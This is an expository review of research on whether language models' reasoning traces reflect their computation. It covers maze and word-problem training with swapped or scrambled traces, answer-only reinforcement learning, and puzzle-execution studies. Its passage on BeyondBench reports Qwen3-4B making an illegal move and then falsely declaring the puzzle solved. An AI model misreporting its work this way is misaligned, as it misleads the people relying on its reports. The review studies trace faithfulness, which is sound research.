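The other explanation is that the network computes towards the end of the chain of dependencies without considering the question. It could learn to do this because iGSM's training questions always ask for the quantity at the end of the chain, the one that nothing else depends on. Adding more irrelevant sentences to the problem doesn't distinguish this strategy from one that uses the question. When Puduppully and colleagues added them, at most 1.3% of correctly answered problems had unneeded steps in the trace.

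Asking about a different quantity in the same problem helps show whether a network ignores the question. Suppose the manatee problem asks how many salivary glands each manatee has, instead of how many organs a salt marsh has. A network that ignores the question would still compute the organs. When the questions were changed this way, the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions included unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% at 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in problems with more irrelevant sentences. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities computed led to the quantity originally asked for, although such quantities made up only 18–28% of those available.

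Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimal traces result from how iGSM poses its questions. The pattern of errors does show that the old endpoint influences the network. But after the question changed, more than 90% of the correctly answered problems still had minimal traces, which would be impossible if the network always computed towards that endpoint. The network appears to choose steps mostly according to the question, with a bias towards the kind of question it saw in training.

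Ye and colleagues had seen the same unneeded steps in their own tests with changed questions. On their medium-difficulty problems, the probe for needed quantities was right 93–96% of the time overall, but only 32–49% of the time for the unneeded quantities that the network went on to compute. The probe usually marked those quantities as needed, so many of the unneeded steps could be predicted from the network's activations before it had written anything.

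## Models trained on wrong traces or rewarded only for answers

If a trace helps a model because of its content, training the model on traces with irrelevant content should remove the benefit. Researchers test this by pairing each training problem with its correct answer but a wrong trace. They compare the resulting model with one trained on correct traces and one trained on answers alone. The answer-only model is essential because it shows whether correct traces help at all, and by how much.

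### Traces from another maze

Stechly and colleagues made a second version of their maze training sets by shuffling the A* traces among the problems. Each maze kept its own correct path, but the trace before the path now recorded a search of a different maze, with a different start and goal. The swapped traces are well formed and valid for their original mazes. The table shows the share of test mazes for which each network found a correct path.

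| Test mazes | Wilson: answers only | Wilson: correct traces | Wilson: swapped traces | Searchformer-style: correct traces | Searchformer-style: swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 44.6% | 51.0% |
| Depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 62.1% | 95.4% |
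| Searchformer-style | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.2% | 89.1% |

On Wilson mazes, the swapped traces helped as much as the correct ones. The 3.4-point lead means little, since two runs of the same training can differ by more than that. Neither network trained on swapped traces wrote a valid trace. In about 90% of outputs from the network trained on Wilson mazes, the first error was exploring a wall or closing a cell that was not on the open list, as expected from a search of a different maze.

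The swapped network solved 95.4% of the open caves made by the drunkard's walk, compared with 62.1% for the network trained on correct traces. A second pair of runs gave 87.8% and 66.3%. The swapped network's lead is too large to be noise. Stechly and colleagues conclude that traces help for reasons unconnected with the meaning a reader would find in them.

The swapped network's lead could also arise because the Searchformer-style network trained on correct traces does use its trace. A network that derives its path from its search is likely to get the path wrong when the search fails. Across the five test sets, 31.1% of the traces from the network trained on correct traces failed to parse, compared with 4.5% from the swapped network. A network whose trace is unrelated to the maze can write a familiar kind of trace even for an unusual maze.

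It is unclear why an irrelevant trace helps. The extra tokens may let the network do more computation before it answers, as filler tokens can. Or the network may learn something general from the traces during training, such as which cells are neighbours. Training a network on filler of the same length would help separate these explanations, but the study has no such comparison.

The results were quite different for Qwen3-8B, the larger model already trained on ordinary language. With swapped traces it solved 98.0% of Wilson mazes, slightly fewer than the 99.7% it solved when trained on answers alone. On depth-first mazes it solved 76.6% with swapped traces, 78.2% when trained on answers alone and 99.3% with correct traces, so only correct traces helped. On the caves, training on answers alone worked best (61.5%) and swapped traces worst (38.1%). Stechly and colleagues describe these results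 as largely consistent with those of the small networks, because the swapped-trace model far outperformed the original Qwen model, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But the original model had not been trained on mazes, so that comparison mostly measures the benefit of any maze training.

### Mixing correct and swapped traces

Stechly and colleagues also varied the share of swapped traces in a set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy was high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and lower when the set mixed the two. The networks solved 64.7% of the mazes with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. The researchers infer that consistency in the training traces matters more than correctness.

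Multiplying these figures by the share of correct paths that had valid traces gives a more detailed picture:

| Swapped share of training traces | Solved with a valid trace | Solved with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55% of mazes | 10% of mazes |
| 50% | 50% of mazes | 12% of mazes |
| 75% | 18% of mazes | 42% of mazes |

The networks seem to have learned two ways of solving a maze, one accompanied by a valid search trace and the other by an irrelevant one. The second becomes dominant when somewhere between half and three quarters of the training traces are swapped. Accuracy may dip in the middle because each method is learned from only part of the training set. If so, the network trained entirely on swapped traces shows that a network can solve mazes without a meaningful trace, but not that the network trained only on valid traces does so.

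### Swapped traces in word problems

Puduppully and colleagues repeated the experiment on iGSM and got a less favourable result for swapped traces. They also tried a milder kind of damage, in which they replaced the first 10% to 100% of a trace's sentences with one block of the same tokens in random order and left the rest intact. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
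|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| First 75% scrambled | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

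The swapped network did worse than the answer-only network, which wrote no trace. It scored 81.7% on problems of familiar length, but nearly half of those problems needed four operations or fewer, and the answer-only network solved all of these. At ten operations, the swapped network was right 36.6% of the time and the answer-only network 58.2%. At 20 operations and beyond, both scored close to the 15% or so that a program would get by always answering zero. Zero is a common answer because multiplying by zero gives zero.

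The swapped network's traces hardly depended on the question. When asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote three lines about canned peas and the chicken wings in canned broth, all with the value zero, and then gave the right answer, 11. When asked about the animals in a "newt nook", it wrote the same three lines with different letters for two of the quantities, and correctly answered 7. Both problems needed only a few operations, so the network could work out the answers without writing anything useful.

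### Why the two tasks differ

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what makes a problem hard. An unfamiliar maze has a different layout, but the grid stays the same size. A longer iGSM problem requires more calculations in sequence, and theory predicts that a network needs to write down useful intermediate results for such problems. The swapped network's accuracy falls sharply as problems get longer, which fits this explanation. The corresponding test in mazes would give a swapped network longer searches than it trained on, but Stechly and colleagues tested longer searches only with correct traces.

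The form of the answer may also matter, because a maze answer is a long list of moves, so a network can still work step by step after an irrelevant trace, whereas an iGSM answer is a single number. This can't be the whole explanation, because the answer-only maze network also wrote out its path and solved only 10.0% of the Wilson mazes. Maze traces are also much longer, often thousands of tokens, which may let the network do more computation that it doesn't write down. But a modest increase in length doesn't seem to help in iGSM. When Puduppully and colleagues swapped only traces with the same number of operations, so that harder problems came with longer traces, the results barely changed.

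### What survives in a scrambled trace

Scrambling the first 10% of the sentences did not reduce accuracy, even on long problems, although none of the traces that network produced passed the checker. Because the researchers scrambled whole sentences, this setting affected 21% of the tokens. With 30% scrambled, the network still did far better than one trained without traces. With 75% or more scrambled, it usually failed to stop writing on problems longer than those in training, which explains how it could score below chance.

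The scrambled block keeps the names and numbers from the original sentences, so these results are weaker evidence that content doesn't matter than they may appear. A printed example from the 30% network shows how the model can use those names and numbers. The problem requires the total number of supermarkets on Wall Street, which is 22 of one chain plus 14 of another, or 13 modulo 23. The model's trace starts with an unreadable jumble that includes these numbers and the letter B. The first readable sentence then sets another quantity equal to B, with the value 13, and the remaining steps lead to the right answer.

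In a second example, the model needed to add 19 and 14. In the readable part after the jumbled block, it wrote 5 instead of 19, calculated correctly from there, and answered 19 when the right answer was 10. The model may have worked out the values while writing the block, or recomputed them when it reached the readable part. Either way, its later steps used the number it wrote in the readable part, right or wrong. A trace can therefore fail the checker and still carry information.

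The same distinction applies to traces with parts missing. Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2025), in *Dualformer*, trained maze networks on A* traces that they shortened at random in four ways:

- Level 1 removes every close operation.
- Level 2 also removes the costs.
- Level 3 also removes 30% of the create operations.
- Level 4 removes the whole trace.

In the maze experiments, a training example kept its full trace 45% of the time and lost it entirely 5% of the time. On the largest mazes, the network trained this way found a shortest path in at least one of 64 attempts for 97.6% of problems, compared with 93.3% for a network trained only on complete traces. Kambhampati and colleagues cite this as an improvement from "wrong traces", but removing lines from a correct search doesn't make the remaining lines false. The experiment shows that a network can do well without a complete record of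 A*, but it doesn't show whether a network can do well with an irrelevant trace.

In *Dualformer*, Su and colleagues made the network answer without writing a trace. It still found a shortest path for 80% of the largest mazes, compared with 30% for a network trained only on answers. Training on traces had improved the computation the network does even when it writes no trace. So if training on traces makes a model more accurate, that is weak evidence that the model uses its trace when it answers a new problem.

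### Wrong traces in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested pretrained models on questions about short texts. One question asks where a man worked while he was employed at a certain university. The correct trace names the relation between the two periods ("during"), then quotes the fact that gives the answer, here that he worked at a museum from 1964 to 1975. The wrong trace names another relation and quotes an irrelevant fact, but is still paired with the correct answer.

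| Questions | Model | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (overlapping periods) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (simple stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
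| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on wrong traces gave higher accuracy than training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. But in five of the seven, correct traces gave lower accuracy than answers alone, so those cases can't show whether wrong content would reduce a benefit. Correct traces helped substantially only for Qwen on MARCO. Wrong traces gave most of the same gain there, which supports the claim that content matters little. The other six comparisons mainly show that these short traces were not much use.

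The wrong traces may also have been less wrong than intended. On the CoTemp questions, the two small models trained to quote irrelevant facts still scored 57% and 74% for quoting the right fact. Either the scoring gives credit for partial matches or the models went back to quoting relevant facts despite their training.

Bhambri and colleagues also report that correct traces led to correct answers for only 28% of test problems. This appears to be the share of all problems where both the trace and the answer were correct, so it doesn't mean that 72% of correct traces ended in a wrong answer. A separate statistical test showed no significant link between correct traces and correct answers in the models trained on wrong traces. This is to be expected, because those models had learned to give correct answers after wrong traces.

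### Rewarding only the answer

Training on wrong traces is artificial, but developers do use rewards that ignore the content of the trace, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. The most common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). According to *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), it compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maze, four succeed, and each success earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes the failed attempts less likely and the successful ones more likely, including any invalid lines they contain.

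Stechly and colleagues applied GRPO to their maze networks, using 10,000 new mazes of the kind each had trained on.

| Network | Test mazes | Correct paths, before and after | Valid traces among correct paths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | Wilson | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | Wilson | 40.8% → 63.7% | 89.0% → 52.1% |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | Searchformer-style | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
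| Wilson, swapped traces | Wilson | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | Searchformer-style | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

Accuracy rose in every case, but trace validity held steady in one of the two networks trained on correct traces and fell sharply in the other. On Wilson mazes, all of the Searchformer-style network's improvement came with invalid traces. The share of mazes it solved with a valid trace fell from 36% to 33%, while the share it solved with an invalid trace rose from 5% to 31%.

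The kind of error also changed. Across the five test sets, the share of this network's traces with parsing errors fell from 31.1% to 21.7%, but the share whose first error was closing a cell not on the open list rose from 18.0% to 40.2%. A network that had learned to skip some create operations would produce this pattern, and its trace might still be a useful, shortened search. The published counts don't show whether the traces contain such shortcuts or are incoherent.

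GRPO seems to strengthen whichever method already works. The share of correct paths with valid traces rose from 84.9% to 91.9% in the network trained with a quarter of its traces swapped, but fell from 30.3% to 13.2% in the one with three quarters swapped. It stayed at zero in the fully swapped networks, as expected, since training can only reinforce valid traces if the network sometimes produces them.

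*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that rewarding large models for answers alone raised their CoT-Pass@K scores at every K up to 1,024. CoT-Pass@K counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both correct reasoning and a correct answer. If correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does, rewarding answers also rewards correct reasoning.

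This doesn't contradict the maze results, because CoT-Pass@K can rise just because a model solves more problems, even if the share of right answers with faulty reasoning stays the same. The Wilson-trained network would also have improved on a similar measure, since the share of mazes it solved with a valid trace rose from about 78% to 88%. The Searchformer-style network would have got slightly worse. The effect on validity depends on whether producing valid traces is the easiest way for that particular model to earn a reward.

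*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of a wrong step from that of a wrong answer. Swapping whole traces can't do this because the answers are always right. The experimenters instead corrupt the first or last equation, carry the error forward, and separately choose whether the final answer is right. They use six kinds of error and corrupt between 10% and 100% of the examples, which gives 361 training set-ups, including the uncorrupted one.

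### Should people read traces as thoughts?

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude from this work that people should stop treating intermediate tokens as a model's reasoning or thoughts. They accept that the tokens improve accuracy and that some passages may have a meaning people can interpret, but deny that the tokens must have one. They suspect that any match between the tokens and the model's computation may be a coincidence, because models learn from text in which people explain themselves.

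They offer a different account of why traces help, which they call speculative. A trace may work as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A that makes a correct solution more likely:

P(correct | T + A) > P(correct | T)

Training would then teach the model to produce a suitable A for each task. A need not make sense to a person for the inequality to hold. Kambhampati and colleagues point to research on apparently nonsensical strings that cause models to ignore their safety training. But the inequality also holds when A is a correct calculation that the model reads and uses, so it does not favour their account over the ordinary one.

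Most of the direct evidence for the position comes from experiments by the same research group, including the maze, question-answering and iGSM studies. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite work by Dacheng Li and others, who trained a smaller model on traces for maths and programming problems in which many of the operations were wrong. The model still performed much better than it had before this training. As with Qwen3-8B, that comparison doesn't show whether training on answers alone would have improved it as much.

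A more basic objection is that networks trained on swapped and correct traces may work in different ways, even if they are equally accurate. A swapped trace contains no information about the answer, so the network is likely to learn to ignore its content. A correct trace contains almost everything the network needs, so using it is an easy way to reduce mistakes. The swapped network's performance therefore shows that a network can do well on Wilson mazes without meaningful traces, but not that a network trained on meaningful traces ignores their content.

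The iGSM results strengthen this objection. At 20 operations, the network trained on correct traces was right 83.3% of the time, while the swapped and answer-only networks were close to guessing. Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, accept that the meaning of a trace seems to matter when a model handles longer problems. They object only to treating a plausible trace as a reliable derivation. Kambhampati and colleagues also state that no theory causally connects the meaning of the tokens with the solution. That claim is too strong, because theory does establish such a connection under narrow conditions, as in the task of tracking five balls.

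Kambhampati and colleagues have stronger evidence for their warning about users. They describe an experiment in which people judged answers they could not check. Seeing a trace or a summary of one made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the question-answering study, 100 participants rated four kinds of trace and found the long ones from DeepSeek-R1 hardest to follow, although training on those traces gave the highest accuracy in all but one of the models. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore advise people to check the solution itself, with a program where one exists, instead of judging it by how sensible the trace looks.

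## Large models asked to follow a given procedure

The small networks in the maze and word-problem experiments had to learn their procedure from examples. With a large model, researchers can put the procedure in the prompt, so any mistakes can't be due to not knowing the method. In principle, such a test measures only execution, meaning whether the model can apply a known rule many times in a row without losing track of the state.

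### Four puzzles and a simulator

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested large models on four puzzles that a program can check move by move:

- Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size. The player moves one disk at a time, never onto a smaller disk, until the whole stack is on the third peg. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
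- Checker Jumping has n red and n blue checkers in a line, with one empty space between the colours. The two colours must change places by sliding forward or by jumping over one checker of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing has n actors and their n agents, who share a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World requires the player to rearrange stacks of blocks.

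The models answered with a list of moves, and a simulator carried them out and recorded the first illegal one. It accepted any legal route to the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest. The researchers analysed 25 samples per model at each puzzle size. On Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with five disks, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more disks their accuracy dropped to about zero.

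Shojaee and colleagues then added the algorithm to the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same problem sizes. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding them.

For Tower of Hanoi this is reasonable, though a model that already knows the algorithm gains nothing from reading it. The researchers therefore repeated the test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied is a backtracking search, which tries each possible move and backs up from dead ends. A model that followed it exactly would still have to search for the solution, so this test doesn't measure execution alone. The wording of both prompts, "can use", also allowed the model to use the algorithm without requiring it.

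The position of the first wrong move was erratic. With 10 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first mistake often came at around move 100, but with 12 disks it came before move 50. This is odd because the first 1,023 moves for 12 disks are the complete solution for 10 disks. To free the largest of 12 disks, the player must first move the other 11 to the middle peg, and that begins with moving the top 10 to the third peg. A program running the algorithm would execute those moves equally reliably in both puzzles.

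Chance could account for some of this. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of moves will fail within the first 50 moves in about 40% of attempts and get past move 100 in about 37%. Two attempts can therefore differ this much even if the model is equally reliable in both.

### Objections to the puzzle results

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the design of the tests had produced the failures. One of the objections, that the original study counted unsolvable puzzles as failures, was clearly right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from a revised version, but pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though solving the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings.

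*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. With a boat for four, the model reliably got 100 pairs across. This case is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, one pair at a time. Nobody is separated from their agent, and the solution takes 197 nearly identical crossings. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there is much less room for error.

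Lawsen's other main objection was that long solutions don't fit within the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require, but not for 13 disks. The models were already failing at eight disks, where the full solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that the models cut their answers short. One model had stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move in the middle of one, and with eight disks the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50 out of 255.

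Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and restarting it from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so long outputs can't have been the only problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks, and they often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule. A legality checker would pass every move of such a trace and find a fault only when the trace ended without reaching the goal.

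Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. In a small number of trials, they almost always wrote a correct one, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. These models evidently knew the procedure, but a computer executes the program, so the result is not evidence that a model can carry out the steps itself. Shojaee and colleagues add that such programs are probably common in training data.

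The objections remove some of the evidence from River Crossing but leave the main finding about Tower of Hanoi in place. Models of early 2025 could state the algorithm but not carry it out for a few hundred moves. Whether this shows a deep limit on reasoning or only a small error rate is a separate question.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, independently of the other moves. The chance of getting n moves right in a row is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 28% for the 127 moves of the seven-disk puzzle.

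| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect run at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of solving the whole puzzle falls from 73% with five disks to under 1% with nine, even though it is equally good at every move.

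A sudden collapse in accuracy is weak evidence about how a model works. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) interpret it differently in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then fell abruptly, often by more than 50%. They hypothesized that accuracy would decline gradually if a model used genuine algorithmic reasoning, and abruptly if it relied on learned patterns. But they also estimate the chance of solving Tower of Hanoi as the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. That formula predicts an abrupt drop for any process that makes occasional mistakes, even one that uses the right rule throughout.

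The error rate on individual steps is more informative. Researchers measure it by starting the model from a correct position and asking for a single move.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by making a separate request to the model for each move. Even at 99.9% accuracy per move, a single continuous attempt would have practically no chance of success. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. An ordinary program then put the new position into the next prompt.

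The program also repeated each request until one reply was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all its wrong replies are identical. The chance that the right reply wins with a lead of k votes is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If p is 0.999 and k is 3, the wrong reply wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of a perfect run over a million moves is about 99.9%. With a lead of two votes, it would be about 35%. Meyerson and colleagues show that the lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

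The program discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in a thousand short replies was wrong, compared with roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens. With these precautions, gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without special training in reasoning, completed the puzzle without an error. Most moves needed only a few votes, though one took 18 rounds.

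The experiment tested gpt-4.1-mini together with a program that split up the task, carried the state from one request to the next and settled disagreements. It doesn't show that the model could write a valid trace of this length by itself.

This design provides unusually good evidence that the model used the written steps, because each request included only the position from the previous reply and the model had no other source for it. In a normal trace, the model can also work out the position again from the original question. The design does not show what the model did within each reply.

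The choice of algorithm also matters, because two tests can both provide "the algorithm" yet require the model to keep track of quite different states. One standard method for an even number of disks is to move the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, on every other turn. On the turns in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. To choose a move this way, the player needs to know only the top disk on each peg and the previous move. The recursive algorithm that Shojaee and colleagues supplied breaks the puzzle into smaller puzzles, and a model that follows it must also remember which of those are unfinished.

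### Steps that go wrong again and again

Voting works only if the right reply is more common than any particular wrong one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that this was true for Tower of Hanoi but not for Checker Jumping. The study gave the models a strategy for each puzzle that never requires backtracking. The models had to write the position after every move, which made it possible to distinguish a badly chosen move from a position written down incorrectly.

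When OpenAI's o4-mini solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks one step at a time, its error rate was at most 0.08 on every step. In Checker Jumping, its error rate was near zero on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, it was wrong more than half the time on a few particular steps. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 checkers of each colour.

An average error rate hides such steps. The puzzle with 12 checkers of each colour takes 168 moves. If a model failed 60% of the time on one move and never on the rest, its average error rate would be only 0.36%. If the errors were spread evenly, the chance of a perfect run would be 55%, but here it would be 40%. Voting on the difficult move would lower that chance further if the wrong replies were all the same. The right reply would be the first to lead by three votes 23% of the time, and the first to lead by ten votes less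 than 2% of the time.

The experiments followed this pattern. Voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 checkers of each colour, but only from 0% to 16% with 12.

The models usually chose the right move but miscounted the checkers when they wrote out the new position. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave out one red checker from a long row, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers, as the disks are numbered in Tower of Hanoi, would prevent many of these mistakes, but they didn't test this. Different models had trouble with largely different steps, so the difficulty doesn't come only from the puzzle.

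The LEAD method gives the model more context when its first votes disagree. The model writes out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it, and the votes come from these longer passages. On the hardest step of the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier.

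With LEAD, o4-mini succeeded in 76% of attempts with 13 checkers of each colour, a size at which one-step voting failed. Each attempt used about 7 million tokens, compared with about 1.5 million for one-step voting. LEAD can still accept a mistake if all the first votes agree on it. For GPT-5.2 with 17 of each colour, this happened so often that the researchers raised the number of first votes to 70.

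These limits depend on the model. GPT-5.2 could handle larger puzzles than o4-mini. Both models date from 2025, and none of the puzzle studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the sizes at which these models failed are not current limits.

### When one mistake leads to another

GPT-5.2's hard step shows that what a model has just written can change its chance of a mistake on the next step, in this case by lowering it. If GPT-5.2 got the first of eight moves right, it usually got the others right too. The effect was weaker in o4-mini.

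According to Pushkin and Abbé's summary, Sinha and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that models do worse on long tasks partly because their own earlier mistakes influence them, an effect called self-conditioning. More errors may be a likely continuation of text that already contains errors.

Self-conditioning makes it harder to tell original errors from propagated ones. Suppose a model makes a false calculation at step 20 and a separate one at step 30. A checker that tests each step from the written state would count two original errors, but the model might not have made the second without the first. Counting errors after the first wrong step can therefore understate a model's competence.

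Self-conditioning can't easily explain the first wrong step. If the model has written only the trace, it has made no earlier mistake that could influence that step, so the chance of a perfect trace depends only on how often the model errs after correct text. The explanation works better when a model thinks at length before writing its final list of moves, because the thinking may already contain failed attempts. In the study by Shojaee and colleagues, almost none of the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its thinking were correct once the puzzle had eight or more disks.

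### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, used arithmetic instead of a puzzle. Each prompt gives two numbers, S₁ and S₂, and a list of instructions such as S₃ = S₁ + S₂ and S₄ = S₃ − S₂. The model has to carry them out in order and return the last value. The researchers created 55,000 such problems with 5 to 95 steps and tested 15 open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters.

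Averaged over the models, the first answer was right for 63% of 5-step procedures but only 20% of 95-step ones. Accuracy was also about 24 percentage points lower when instructions could refer to values from up to seven steps back than when they used only the most recent values.

Accuracy falls substantially with length, but much less than it would if errors were independent. In that case, a model that completes 5 steps correctly 63% of the time would complete 95 steps, 19 times as many, with probability 0.63¹⁹, or about 0.02%. The observed rate is 20%, a thousand times higher. The average covers strong and weak models as well as easy and hard operations, so no single error rate per step describes the whole group. Strong models on easy operations probably supply most of the right answers at 95 steps.

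Some of the wrong answers may also have little to do with following the procedure. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Results of long procedures involving multiplication could have more than 190 digits, and answers had to match the reference to three decimal places. A model could therefore carry out every instruction in the right order and be marked wrong for rounding a very large number. Number size doesn't explain all the errors, because accuracy also fell as procedures got longer when the starting numbers were small, and large values were not consistently harder for every model.

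The models often failed to finish. As procedures grew from 5 steps to 95, the share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points. Missing answers counted as wrong. Traces with too few steps also became more common in all 15 models. For Qwen3-4B, the share of traces with exactly the right number of steps fell by 54 percentage points, almost entirely because more traces were too short.

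The researchers counted steps by searching for the word "Step" followed by a number, which is a much weaker test than a trace checker. It can't detect a wrong calculation, and it counts a trace as too short if the model combines two instructions in one line or labels its steps differently. It also shows little about models that do most of the work without writing steps. OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model often gave its answer near the start, without visible intermediate steps. A short trace is therefore a reason to check for omitted work, but it doesn't prove that the model skipped a calculation.

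Once a model had given a wrong answer, it almost never gave the right one later in the same output. Counting a problem as solved if any of the model's answers was right raised average accuracy by only about 0.03 percentage points.

### A trace that announces success

A model can also break a rule and continue without acknowledging the error. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. The prompt gave the rules but no algorithm. At move 23, the model placed disk 5 on disk 3, which is smaller. It continued until move 63, then stated that all the disks were on the third peg.

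A reader could reject this claim without replaying the moves, because seven disks need at least 127 moves and 63 is the number needed for six. A simulator would also report the illegal move, but the model may have gone wrong earlier. In the shortest solution for seven disks, disk 5 moves only at moves 16, 48, 80 and 112. If the published move numbers are right, the model had already left that solution before it broke a rule. A legality checker would then put the first wrong step at move 23, and an exact-match checker would put it earlier.

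The final announcement is a separate error, because the model had to state the position of the disks and the position it gave did not follow from the moves it had listed. A checker that reads only the moves or only the claim of success would miss this mismatch.

### Which text researchers can check

Researchers can check a model's reasoning only if its developer lets them see it, so Shojaee and colleagues mostly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models in 2025. For o3-mini, they could check the final list of moves but not the attempts that came before it. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own servers, where they could record every token. Researchers can do the same with any model whose weights can be downloaded.

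Although the researchers had full access to the model's thinking, they checked only part of it. Their program searched for complete lists of moves and ran each list through the simulator. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. On medium-difficulty puzzles, correct solutions tended to come later. These results would not include ideas the model described in words or lists it left unfinished.

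Pushkin and Abbé avoided the problem by asking for the steps as part of the answer. This gave them a complete record of moves and positions that a program could check, even for o4-mini and GPT-5.2. But a reasoning model reasons before it answers, so it may have worked out the moves in text that the program had no access to.

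## Line-by-line simulation of computer programs

The interpreter that runs a computer program can supply the standard for checking a model's simulation of it, whereas a maze search or a logic puzzle needs a specially written checker. Python, for example, lets a programmer attach a tracing function that records each line as it runs and the value of every variable afterwards. Researchers can compare the model's written simulation with this record step by step. The same tool works for any program that runs, so they can use any such program as the reference algorithm.

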